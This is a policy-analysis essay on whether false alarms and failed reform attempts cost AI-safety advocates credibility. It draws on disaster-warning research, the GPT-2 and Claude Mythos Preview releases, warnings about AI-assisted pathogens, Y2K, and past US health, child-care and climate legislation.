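Advocates could study how legislators respond to warnings through outreach they already plan to do. A group planning to write to all of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States could send an early warning to a randomly chosen half, then compare how the two halves answer a later request for a meeting. Randomising whole states would be safer, because legislators in the same chamber talk to one another, but with only 50 units to compare, a small effect would be very hard to detect.

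## False alarms and the credibility of later warnings

Researchers have studied repeated warnings about weather and other hazards for decades, partly to find out whether false alarms lead to more deaths. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so people in tornado-prone counties have received many warnings without a tornado. Forecasters fear a false alarm effect, in which people take later warnings less seriously, and AI safety advocates worry about the same effect among politicians.

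### Shocks, road salt and tornadoes

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the founding laboratory work on false alarms by threatening volunteers with a painful shock and then cancelling it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. In some experiments, volunteers received three successive warnings before the shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so immediately after the first warning. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) devotes a chapter to restoring credibility by explaining why an alarm was false. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise recommends that agencies be open to limit scepticism.

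*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which University of Washington students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most participants got advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salt. They analysed results from 354 people. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives fuller results from the same experiment.

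| Chance of freezing that triggered advice to salt | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that people behaved as they would have without any advice. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance fell sharply at the strictest setting, where the program failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, compared with two at the 20% threshold. LeClerc suspected that these misses caused the drop. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions among people who received advice alone.

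An adviser who speaks up only when nearly certain can lose influence too. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people paid for protection over ten simulated seasons. They spent less when forecasts tended to give false alarms. When forecasts tended to miss dangerous seasons, they spent more, because they stopped believing reassuring forecasts. If the same happens with AI, a disaster after years of official reassurance would discredit the people who gave that reassurance and might make the public more willing to accept precautions.

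The best-known evidence from real disasters is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, with other measured factors held constant. Longer advance warning reduced casualties by about as much, so the National Weather Service could not expect to save lives by detecting more tornadoes but issuing more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes.

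Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties but not on who took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) tried to fill that gap by telephoning 804 people in the weeks after 17 weather events. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking action were about 18% lower where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

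Yet these people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. It is hard to see how a ratio that people don't notice could make them complacent, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. The survey's response rate was also 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

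Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the American Southeast, where on average nearly nine in ten warnings in a respondent's county had been false. The county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. Trainor and colleagues report that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no false alarm effect either.

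Repeated false alarms can lead some people in a community to ignore warnings while helping others prepare. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a siren that warns of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody joined him. But the director of the town's centre for older people said the alarms had left her staff better prepared.

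The field studies don't support the belief that a few false alarms make people stop listening. They are consistent with a moderate loss of credibility, though, and AI warnings may be more vulnerable to it. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while pausing AI development could cost companies billions of dollars, which gives them a strong incentive to remember every warning that did not come true. Tornado warnings also come from a public agency that is right about a quarter of the time, and the audience soon knows the outcome. A warning about human extinction has no date by which it can be judged wrong, and there are no past human extinctions against which to check the speaker's accuracy.

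How much credibility a false alarm costs also seems to depend on how people judge the mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. Advocates who can show that the evidence supported a warning when they gave it may lose less credibility than the outcome alone suggests.

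### Does stating a probability help?

Some of the students in the road-salting experiment saw the probability of freezing along with the advice. At the 20% threshold, this raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust at that threshold rose from 2.42 to 2.83, which could have been due to chance, but the gain across all four thresholds was statistically significant. Adding the probability helped more than making the advice less prone to false alarms.

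*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a similar game, also found that flat recommendations were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because of their false certainty. A forecast that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster used probabilities was a poor substitute for giving them.

Warnings stated as probabilities also lose less credibility when no catastrophe follows. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year and another puts it at 1%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 73% if the first is right and 97% if the second is. A listener who initially found them equally believable should still give the first a 43% chance of being right. But a listener who remembers the first expert as predicting a catastrophe within three years should conclude that the prediction failed. This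 is why Leicht's complaint that hedges disappear in short meetings matters.

Giving a probability can also make a warning less effective. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worth its cost once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast, evidently because they took a low number as a reason not to act. Many warnings about AI concern a small chance of an enormous loss, so honestly stating a 5% chance may protect the speaker's reputation without getting people to take the precaution.

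### Looking silly by 2028

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies extreme risks from technology, worried that efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, though he did not rule out an earlier arrival, and the public was hearing a more urgent message. He imagined that by 2028 AI would be useful and would have caused some real harms but no catastrophe, making the "2023 furore" look a bit silly. Leaders who had staked their reputations on the danger would be embarrassed just as the period of greatest risk was beginning and their support mattered most.

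He did not conclude that the warnings were a mistake, but he wanted advocates to say openly that nobody knew the date, and to avoid celebrating a public debate they might lose again within five years. He also wanted them to pursue shared aims, such as outside testing and licensing, with researchers on AI's present harms, who were likely to look right sooner.

One reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI in 2033 would be doing impressive things and people would expect more, so they would have little reason to think the advocates of 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive AI that mostly benefits people would look harmless, and that critics would say "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful.

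People who warned about AI risk faced something like the embarrassment of a false alarm early on. In August 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, declared that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. AI had improved a great deal since 2023, but that progress alone did not protect them from this criticism. However, Sacks already opposed heavy regulation and may have been looking for a reason to dismiss them.

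The first reply looks better by late 2026, given the new openness to regulation that Amodei saw after Claude Mythos Preview. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, points out that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real incidents. Progress in a specific dangerous ability revived the warnings, whereas the reader had general progress in mind.

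But Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing a world in which dangerous AI takes more than a decade to arrive, and the events of 2026 suggest that it will arrive sooner. Those events don't show what would have happened to advocates' credibility after ten uneventful years. If progress had slowed in 2025, Sacks's verdict might have lasted.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI released a small version but held back the largest, citing the risk of machine-written fake news and spam. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. Many AI researchers thought this was absurd or a publicity stunt. A popular joke was to ask whether it was safe to publish a program that recognises handwritten digits, a standard beginner's exercise. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the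 full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning was mostly wrong about GPT-2 but early about language models in general, since stronger successors did make spam and propaganda cheap to produce. OpenAI also described the staged release as an experiment in responsible publication, which makes the mockery a little unfair. A precaution that delays a release by nine months can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

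Seven years later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper, and Clark had been OpenAI's policy director at the time. Both were now leading Anthropic and again saying that a model was too dangerous for general release. If GPT-2 had done lasting damage to its backers' reputations, the damage should have appeared here.

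Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who said the Mythos announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests, and that its release had caused no disaster.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence two months later. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Part of the dispute arose because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and on others the best models were already close to the maximum score.

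The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype but left open how much better the model was at finding flaws.

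None of the objections that Epoch AI reviewed, including the complaint about access, depends on what OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Memories of that episode may still have made some people quicker to doubt Anthropic, but nobody seems to have measured this. A survey could have asked AI researchers whether they remembered it and then what they thought of Mythos Preview, though those who remembered would tend to be older and would differ from younger researchers in other ways too.

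Whatever harm the memory of the 2019 warning did, it did not prevent people with influence from taking the new one seriously. Major technology companies joined the programme within days, and the UK's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, wrote that people had refused to believe earlier warnings but that key people now did. Independent evidence seems to have mattered much more than the track record of those giving the warning. OpenAI had asked people in 2019 to imagine future misuse, whereas in 2026 software companies could inspect flaws in their own code and a government body could run the model itself.

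### Warnings about pathogens

In December 2024, Leicht wrote that warnings about AI-assisted pathogens had damaged advocates' credibility. The evidence at the time supported his view that the risk was still limited. In a RAND study published in January 2024, teams planning a hypothetical biological attack produced plans that were no more viable with a chatbot's help than with the internet alone.

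The results changed within months. In 2025 the research group SecureBio tested models on difficult, practical virology questions, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities. Anthropic added safeguards against biological misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe harm.

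Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do with models from late 2026.

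Whether the warning was false depends on which version people heard. Anyone who said in 2023 that chatbots already made biological weapons easy to build was wrong. Amodei told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 of a substantial risk that AI would fill in the missing steps within two to three years. That forecast covered mid-2025 to mid-2026, and companies began to add safeguards just before that period started. Leicht wrote before anyone could have judged the forecast. The trial's results suggest that it may still have been somewhat early. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 is imperfect support for the forecast because Amodei runs the company.

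Credibility can fall as soon as a feared event fails to happen, but it recovers only if the audience is still paying attention when the evidence changes. A politician who lost patience in 2024 may not have followed the later evidence. Advocates could improve their chances of regaining credibility by returning to the same officials with the original forecast, its date and the new test results, including those that weaken their case. This would fit the finding that explanations and openness limit the damage from false alarms.

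### When prevention works

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so 2000 would appear as 00 and programs might treat it as 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, power stations and banks could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent years repairing their systems, and the US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the warnings had been a hoax.

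The lack of major Y2K failures could mean that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary. Critics pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less and had few serious failures. Defenders answered that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Some errors were missed, including one in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Most likely, the danger was real and some of the spending was wasteful, but the absence of disaster cannot show how much was wasted.

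Engineers working on the Y2K bug could prove the danger in advance by setting a test machine's clock forward and watching the program fail. Most people who warn about AI can't demonstrate the danger this way. Tests of AI models with their safeguards removed come close, since they can show what a model would help people do if companies released it unprotected.

If Project Glasswing prevents major cyberattacks, critics could say that Claude Mythos Preview was never very dangerous, as some already say about GPT-5.5. The best answer would be the vulnerabilities that companies found and repaired, especially if engineers could show that the model could exploit them before the repairs. A comparable record for pathogens would be harder to publish, because details of what the safeguards blocked might help the people they were meant to stop.

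## Failed American reforms and the years before the next attempt

A false warning mainly hurts whoever gave it, but a failed bill may also become harder to revive, even for new sponsors with clean records. Much of the evidence people cite for this comes from four famous failures of American reform. Congress passed something comparable to three of the failed reforms 12 to 16 years later, but it has passed nothing comparable to the fourth in almost 55 years.

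The length of the gap between attempts does not show what caused it. In *Analyzing Failed Institutional Change Attempts*, Issar and Dilling note that a failed attempt might have little lasting effect, or might make an institution more resistant to later attempts. It might also help a later attempt by spreading ideas, building a coalition or winning concessions.

### Truman's health insurance and Medicare

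In 1945 President Harry Truman asked Congress for national health insurance that people would pay into as they did for Social Security, the federal pension system. He campaigned on it in 1948 and won, but by 1950 the proposal had failed.

Skocpol (1995), in *The Time Is Never Ripe*, describes how opponents mobilised against the plan. The American Medical Association had members in thousands of communities, and private insurers and large employers had their own reasons to object. The early Cold War let them all attack the plan as "socialised medicine". Reformers had thought national insurance was inevitable and were not ready for an ideological fight. Much the same had happened between 1916 and 1920, when opponents of state health insurance called it German.

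In July 1965, 15 years after Truman's defeat, Congress created Medicare for older people and Medicaid for poor people. Truman's allies had helped make this possible by giving up on covering everyone at once and concentrating on the elderly, whom Social Security already reached. The main federal step before 1965 was a 1960 law that helped states pay for the medical care of older people with low incomes. The next serious attempts at universal coverage came in the 1970s.

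The defeat may also have closed off the option of national health insurance. Employers had started to offer health insurance during the Second World War, partly because of wage controls. After Truman's plan failed, strong unions bargained for generous company schemes, which gave many families coverage they were afraid to lose. But company insurance was already spreading before the defeat, so reformers who waited until 1960 would have met much the same obstacle. That obstacle was therefore due to delay at least as much as to the failed attempt.

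A rival explanation for the 15-year wait is that reformers lacked the votes. Conservative southern Democrats often sided with Republicans, and Medicare passed only after the 1964 election gave Democrats more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers. The doctors' association was still organised against Medicare but could not stop it.

In a rare case of deliberate restraint, President Franklin Roosevelt left health insurance out of the Social Security Act because he feared that doctors would defeat the whole bill. The Act passed and became popular, which later helped Medicare's sponsors present their plan as an extension of it. Yet ten years of restraint did not weaken the doctors' association, and the delay gave private insurers time to develop an interest in the market.

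### Nixon's veto of child care

In 1971 Congress passed the Comprehensive Child Development Act, which would have funded a national network of child-care centres. Poor families would have used them free, and others would have paid according to income. President Richard Nixon vetoed it that December. He objected to its cost and administration, and warned against "communal approaches to child rearing". The Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

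By 1975 the main sponsors, Walter Mondale and John Brademas, already had a comparable bill before Congress. Anonymous leaflets falsely claimed that it would give children legal rights against their parents, and congressional offices received large numbers of angry letters. The bill never reached a vote. Mondale became vice-president in 1977, with Democrats controlling both chambers, but in 1979 the administration declined to support even a modest child-care bill.

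Congress did help in smaller ways. It created a tax credit for child-care costs in 1976 and grants for low-income families in 1990, and it kept expanding Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. In 2021 the House passed child-care subsidies that would have reached most families, but the Senate did not pass them.

The political scientist Kimberly Morgan has connected the fight over the 1971 bill with the rise of the New Right, the conservative movement that later helped to elect Ronald Reagan. If she is right, the attempt to pass the bill helped its opponents organise. Nixon, a Republican, had called in 1969 for a national commitment to children's first five years, but within a few years his successors could hardly take that position.

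But the bill's supporters disagreed about who should run the centres. Teachers' unions wanted public schools to do it, while anti-poverty groups wanted community organisations. High inflation in the 1970s also made it harder to win support for expensive programmes, and the tax credit gave middle-class parents some help without a public system. Any of these problems might have stopped a bill in 1977 even if it had been the first attempt.

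### Clinton's health plan and the Affordable Care Act

President Bill Clinton presented his Health Security plan in September 1993. Private insurers would have competed within an overall budget, and regional bodies called health alliances would have collected payments and enforced the rules. The plan was popular at first, but within a year it had failed without a floor vote in either chamber. Starr (1995), who had helped design the plan, recalled in *What Happened to Health Care Reform?* going "from euphoria to defeat" in one year.

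Skocpol thinks the first six months were decisive. Clinton turned to a crisis in Somalia and a trade agreement, while his own party treated the bill as a starting point for negotiation. In December 1993 the Republican strategist William Kristol urged his party to kill the plan instead of amending it. The Christian Coalition announced a $1.4 million campaign that included 30 million postcards, and interest groups of all kinds spent more than $100 million. The US Chamber of Commerce and the doctors' association had been willing to negotiate but backed away under pressure from conservatives.

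In her 1996 book *Boomerang*, Skocpol argued that the attempt backfired on its makers. Republicans used the plan as a symbol of overbearing government, won the House in November 1994 for the first time in four decades, and then tried to cut existing health programmes. In her 1995 lecture, she had suggested that supporters of universal insurance had very possibly lost their last chance.

Skocpol's forecast was wrong. President Barack Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, and Scheffler (2024) quotes a description of it as the largest reform of the health system since Medicare and Medicaid. Skocpol knew the subject well, so her mistake is a reason not to estimate an option cost in the first year after a defeat.

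Her explanation of the defeat is also a weaker argument for holding back than the title *Boomerang* suggests. Clinton had promised to avoid large new taxes, so his plan relied on regulation to control costs and offered little to people who already had insurance. She argued that Americans accept federal spending that benefits them but dislike regulation that doesn't come with generous benefits. She did not think the main problem was that Clinton had moved too early. Although voters had turned against the plan, large majorities still told pollsters after the 1994 election that they wanted to cover more of the uninsured.

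Congress acted on parts of that aim before the next attempt. A 1996 law made it easier to keep insurance when changing jobs, and in 1997 both parties supported a programme for children in families that earned too much for Medicaid but too little to buy insurance. In 2003 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare. Levin-Epstein argued in *How We Got It Anyway* that the Clinton plan still framed the debate long after its defeat. It is hard to say whether the failed attempt made the children's programme possible as a smaller substitute, or whether Congress would have passed it sooner without the fight.

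Both sides of the argument about early attempts can cite the Clinton case because they look at different years. For more than a decade, the defeat made leading Democrats wary of comprehensive plans. When they tried again, they knew from that defeat what to avoid. Paul Starr told Pollack in an interview that Democrats had learned from the failure and adjusted their strategy. Obama let Congress draft much of the law, reassured people who liked their existing insurance, and made early deals with drug companies and hospitals. Hacker (2009), in *Yes We Can?*, had recommended something similar, arguing that Clinton's team had imagined a grand compromise on policy without working out a real political one.

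Success in 2010 doesn't prove that these lessons were correct. Hacker (2001), in *Learning from Defeat?*, found that many of the supposed lessons of 1994 were hasty and weakly grounded. The designers of the 2010 reform may have learned as much from Massachusetts as from Clinton's defeat. In February 1994 only a quarter of Americans claimed to know what a health alliance was, and Clinton couldn't point to anything similar already in operation. By 2009 Massachusetts had been running a near-universal system for over two years, including a public marketplace for private insurance.

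Learning from defeat can also make people too cautious. A critic in New Labor Forum complained that reformers had largely abandoned a single public insurer and asked for far less than was politically possible. If so, the 1994 defeat had an option cost even when reform finally passed, because it left reformers willing to propose only a weaker law. Others would answer that a more ambitious bill would have failed, as the earlier one did.

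### The climate bill and the Inflation Reduction Act

The Waxman–Markey bill would have put a falling limit on most American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. The Senate's Democratic leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) summarises the explanation Skocpol gave in a long report that year. The bill's main backer, an alliance of businesses and environmental groups, bargained with members of Congress instead of rousing supporters, and expected its business partners to deliver Republican votes. Those votes did not come because conservative activists and voters had more influence over Republican politicians than the companies did. Skocpol contrasted this with health reform, which passed in the same Congress with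 the support of a national network of unions and community groups.

Luers (2013) partly blamed charitable foundations for that weakness because they had mostly paid for technical and policy work. Others disagreed with Skocpol, including the climate writer Joe Romm, who thought she should have blamed Obama more for putting little effort into the bill. Unemployment was also close to 10%, and the Senate's rules effectively required 60 votes.

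Twelve years after Senate leaders abandoned the climate bill, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with roughly $370 billion for energy and climate. The act set no limit on emissions and relied mainly on tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. This design, with visible benefits and little new regulation, fits the argument of Skocpol's 1995 lecture. But two Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin, negotiated the final text in private. Although activists had helped make climate a priority for the Democrats, the role of insider bargaining counts against a simple reading of her 2013 report.

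Meanwhile, the Obama administration tightened fuel-economy standards, California opened its own carbon market, and in 2015 Congress extended tax credits for wind and solar power. Waxman–Markey would have cut the emissions it covered to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Without the law, total American emissions in 2020 were about 20% below their 2005 level, though the pandemic and cheap natural gas each accounted for part of the fall. The bill's defeat probably added less to emissions in the first decade than its supporters had feared. It may have added more in later years, when the limit would have become much tighter.

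Cheaper technology is the main alternative to learning as an explanation for 2022. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020, so a subsidy could achieve far more.

### Who controlled Congress

Democrats led all four reforms. The table shows when they next won the presidency and both chambers of Congress after losing that combined control or, for the bill Nixon vetoed, after the veto.

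| Reform | Defeat | Democrats next won full control | Comparable law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's health insurance | 1950 | January 1961 | July 1965, for older and poor people |
| Child development | December 1971 | January 1977 | None |
| Clinton's health plan | September 1994 | January 2009 | March 2010 |
| Climate bill | July 2010 | January 2021 | August 2022 |

Democrats lacked full control of Congress and the presidency for 14 of the 15 and a half years between the defeat of Clinton's health plan and the next major health law, and for ten of the 12 years between the defeat of the climate bill and the next major climate law. Once they regained control, they passed the health law within 14 months and the climate law within 19. Damaged reputations and resistant audiences can therefore explain little of the delay.

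The defeats might have caused the loss of control, as Skocpol argued about 1994. But Democrats lost even more House seats in November 2010, after passing the Affordable Care Act that March, than they had in 1994. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the 1994 result is weak evidence that failing to pass reform hurt Democrats more than passing it would have.

The size of the Democrats' majorities suggests that control of Congress was not the only thing that mattered. They had about 257 House seats in both 1993 and 2009, though a few more Senate seats in 2009. After failing in 2010 with nearly 60 senators, they passed a climate law in 2022 with only 50 and a narrow House majority, partly by writing it as a budget measure, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Tax credits fitted easily into that procedure, whereas a limit on emissions would have been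 hard to include. This is good evidence that changing a reform's design can overcome an earlier defeat.

Child care is the exception. Both chambers of Congress approved the 1971 bill before it was vetoed, but Democrats have not passed a comparable law since, despite having had full control four times, starting in 1977. Of the four cases, this one most supports the fear of a lasting option cost.

Gaps this long would matter for AI even if the earlier defeats played no part in causing them. At the earlier example's constant 1% monthly risk of permanently losing the opportunity, the chance of losing it within 12 years is about 76%. A later attempt with a 50% chance of success would then be worth only about 0.12 today, less than an immediate attempt with a 20% chance. Advocates who expected to wait 12 years for the next window would therefore do better to try now, even if failure would destroy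 every later chance, provided that early success was worth as much as late success. But AI safety has supporters in both American parties, so its windows may depend less on one party winning both the presidency and Congress.

### Defeats that nobody remembers

Historians study these four cases because the defeats were spectacular and the gaps were long. Bills that fail and then pass soon afterwards attract less attention. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Clinton signed one in February 1993, about two weeks after taking office. Like the child-care bill, family leave had passed Congress before a Republican president vetoed it. Including it among the failed reforms would give a very different idea of how long a defeat delays reform.

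Burstein, Bauldry and Froese (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, criticised political scientists for generalising from biased samples of bills, and drew a random sample from the Congress of 1989–90 instead. Even a random sample can miss an idea that survives in another bill. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's traffic safety bill failed, but LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes how Senator Warren Magnuson put much of the proposal into his own bill, which became law in 1966.

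Large reforms are also rare whether or not an earlier attempt failed. Congress passed Social Security in 1935, Medicare in 1965 and the Affordable Care Act in 2010. These laws came 30 and 45 years apart, so a 15-year wait after a failure is not unusually long.

Nobody can know how the 2010 reform would have gone without the failed attempt that began in 1993. Reformers who had never fought for the Clinton plan might have faced less organised opponents, or might have repeated Clinton's mistakes in 2009. Few of the famous cases show reform failing because its supporters waited, though at least one might. In 1974 Nixon offered a plan that would have required employers to insure their workers. Many union leaders held out, hoping for a better plan after that year's elections. Democrats won a large majority, but no plan passed, and almost 20 years went by before Clinton's attempt.

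### Counting bills and ballots

Larger datasets avoid some of the problems with famous cases. González-Aller (2018), in *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, analysed 105,636 House bills introduced between 1979 and 2015. She counted a bill as a repeat if the same member had already introduced one with the same title. Repeats did worse at every stage, after she controlled for factors such as party, seniority and the number of co-sponsors. Each repetition was associated with about 21% lower odds of becoming law.

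If failure caused all of that drop, and the same proportional drop applied to a bill with a 50% chance of passing, one failure would reduce the chance to about 44%. That six-point loss is smaller than the break-even loss of 19 points in the two-period model with its original numbers. However, most bills in Congress have a much lower chance than 50%, and the true effect of failure could be larger or smaller than the association. The most popular proposals often pass the first time, so they never become repeats. Members also reintroduce some bills just to show where they stand. Representative John Dingell did this for decades with his father's national health insurance bill. It never passed, but he was the chief sponsor of the House's health reform bill in 2009.

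Selection can also make repeat attempts look better. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) examined bills from 2003 to 2023 and found that members were more likely to reintroduce the ones with more co-sponsors. Many of the weakest failures are never tried again, so a study of second attempts leaves them out.

Close referendums provide a cleaner comparison, because which side of the threshold a close vote lands on is partly luck. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tracked more than 800 American state policies that had narrowly passed or failed since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed within a few years or decades, and after that the number that had passed levelled off.

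Narrow defeats can therefore often be reversed, but most last. Freitas-Groff found that the best explanation was that people stopped thinking about the issue after a referendum. He saw no sign that voters had changed their minds in response to the policy. Policies likely to attract more public interest later showed less persistence, which is mildly encouraging for AI, since attention to it is more likely to grow than fade. In a smaller study of Congress, he found that failed policies often passed later in a weaker form, as Truman's did.

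Local proposals seem to recover from defeat even more easily. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 American referendums on buying or protecting open land. Towns that narrowly rejected a first proposal tended to vote again soon, and the second attempt succeeded about half the time. Advocates did not revise their proposals in any consistent way, but voters seemed to respond well to revisions. However, few towns have a permanent lobby against parkland, while a national AI law would face opponents who have far more money and remember earlier attempts for longer.

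Both referendum studies compare losing with winning, but advocates deciding whether to wait need to compare losing with not having tried. That comparison might be possible in Britain's House of Commons, which draws lots each session to decide which members get priority for their own bills. Among members who had announced a cause before the draw, researchers could compare the causes of those who won a place with the causes of those who did not over the next ten years. The places would have to go to causes likely to fail, since otherwise the comparison would mix the effects of defeat and success.

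### What costly defeats had in common

The most damaging defeats seem to have been those in which opponents discredited a principle along with a bill. The argument that the federal government should have no part in raising children applies to every later child-care bill, however well drafted. Opponents used the label "socialised medicine" in a similar way against Truman's plan and were still using it against Medicare. Critics of Waxman–Markey mostly called it an energy tax, a charge that didn't apply to a later law made up of subsidies. Newsom's objection to how SB 1047 selected the models it covered was similarly limited to the bill's design.

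After damaging defeats, other arrangements also took the place of the failed reforms. Employer insurance and the child-care tax credit gave people a reason to be content without the larger reform, or to fear it. Voluntary company policies could likewise weaken support for AI regulation, as Karnofsky worried, but this could happen whether advocates had failed or had never tried.

After the less damaging defeats, reformers usually had a smaller measure they could attach to something that already worked. Medicare built on Social Security, the children's health insurance programme on Medicaid, and the climate law on existing tax credits. The reformers' party also returned to power with leaders who still wanted the reform. Some opponents also changed their position. The doctors' association fought Truman's health insurance plan and Medicare, but by 1990 it had its own plan for universal coverage,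 and it gave the 2010 health law qualified support.

Failed attempts to overturn a reform can also hurt its opponents. An OxPol summary of Issar and Dilling's work lists Republican defeats over the Affordable Care Act in Congress and at the Supreme Court in 2012, 2015 and 2021. Polls moved in the law's favour during the failed 2017 repeal effort, when millions of people had coverage to lose. Advocates of an AI measure that never passes would not have that protection, because it came from a law already in force.

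## How defeated campaigns gain or lose strength

A bill that never passes creates no beneficiaries to defend it, but the campaign for it may still end up stronger. Most research on this concerns lawsuits, strikes and ballot votes, where it is easy to see who lost.

A campaign can end up stronger after a defeat even if the defeat did not help it. If public support was rising anyway, a losing campaign will probably finish with more support than it started with. It is harder to tell whether the campaign would have been weaker if it had won or had never fought.

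### What a campaign can gain by losing

The law professor Douglas NeJaime did much to popularise the idea that campaigns can gain from defeat. His *Winning Through Losing* (2011) looked at how lawyers for social movements used their losses in court. Anger at a ruling can bring in members and money. Lawyers can also cite the loss when they appeal to legislators, who may be the only people left able to help.

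One of his main examples is Bowers v. Hardwick, the 1986 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. Gay-rights groups used outrage at the ruling to raise funds and recruit, then campaigned in the states. At least 21 state organisations formed before the Court overruled Bowers in 2003. Eleven states decriminalised sodomy in that time, eight of them through their own courts.

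These figures don't show that the defeat sped up repeal. Every state had a sodomy law in 1961, and 26 had dropped theirs by 1986, or about one a year. After Bowers the pace fell to about two every three years. The remaining states were more conservative, so the ruling may not have caused the slowdown either. Dorf (2014), in *When Do Rights Activists Win By Losing And When Do They Lose By Losing?*, suspects that Bowers delayed the Supreme Court's recognition of gay rights and made its later rulings more timid, but he admits he can't be confident of this.

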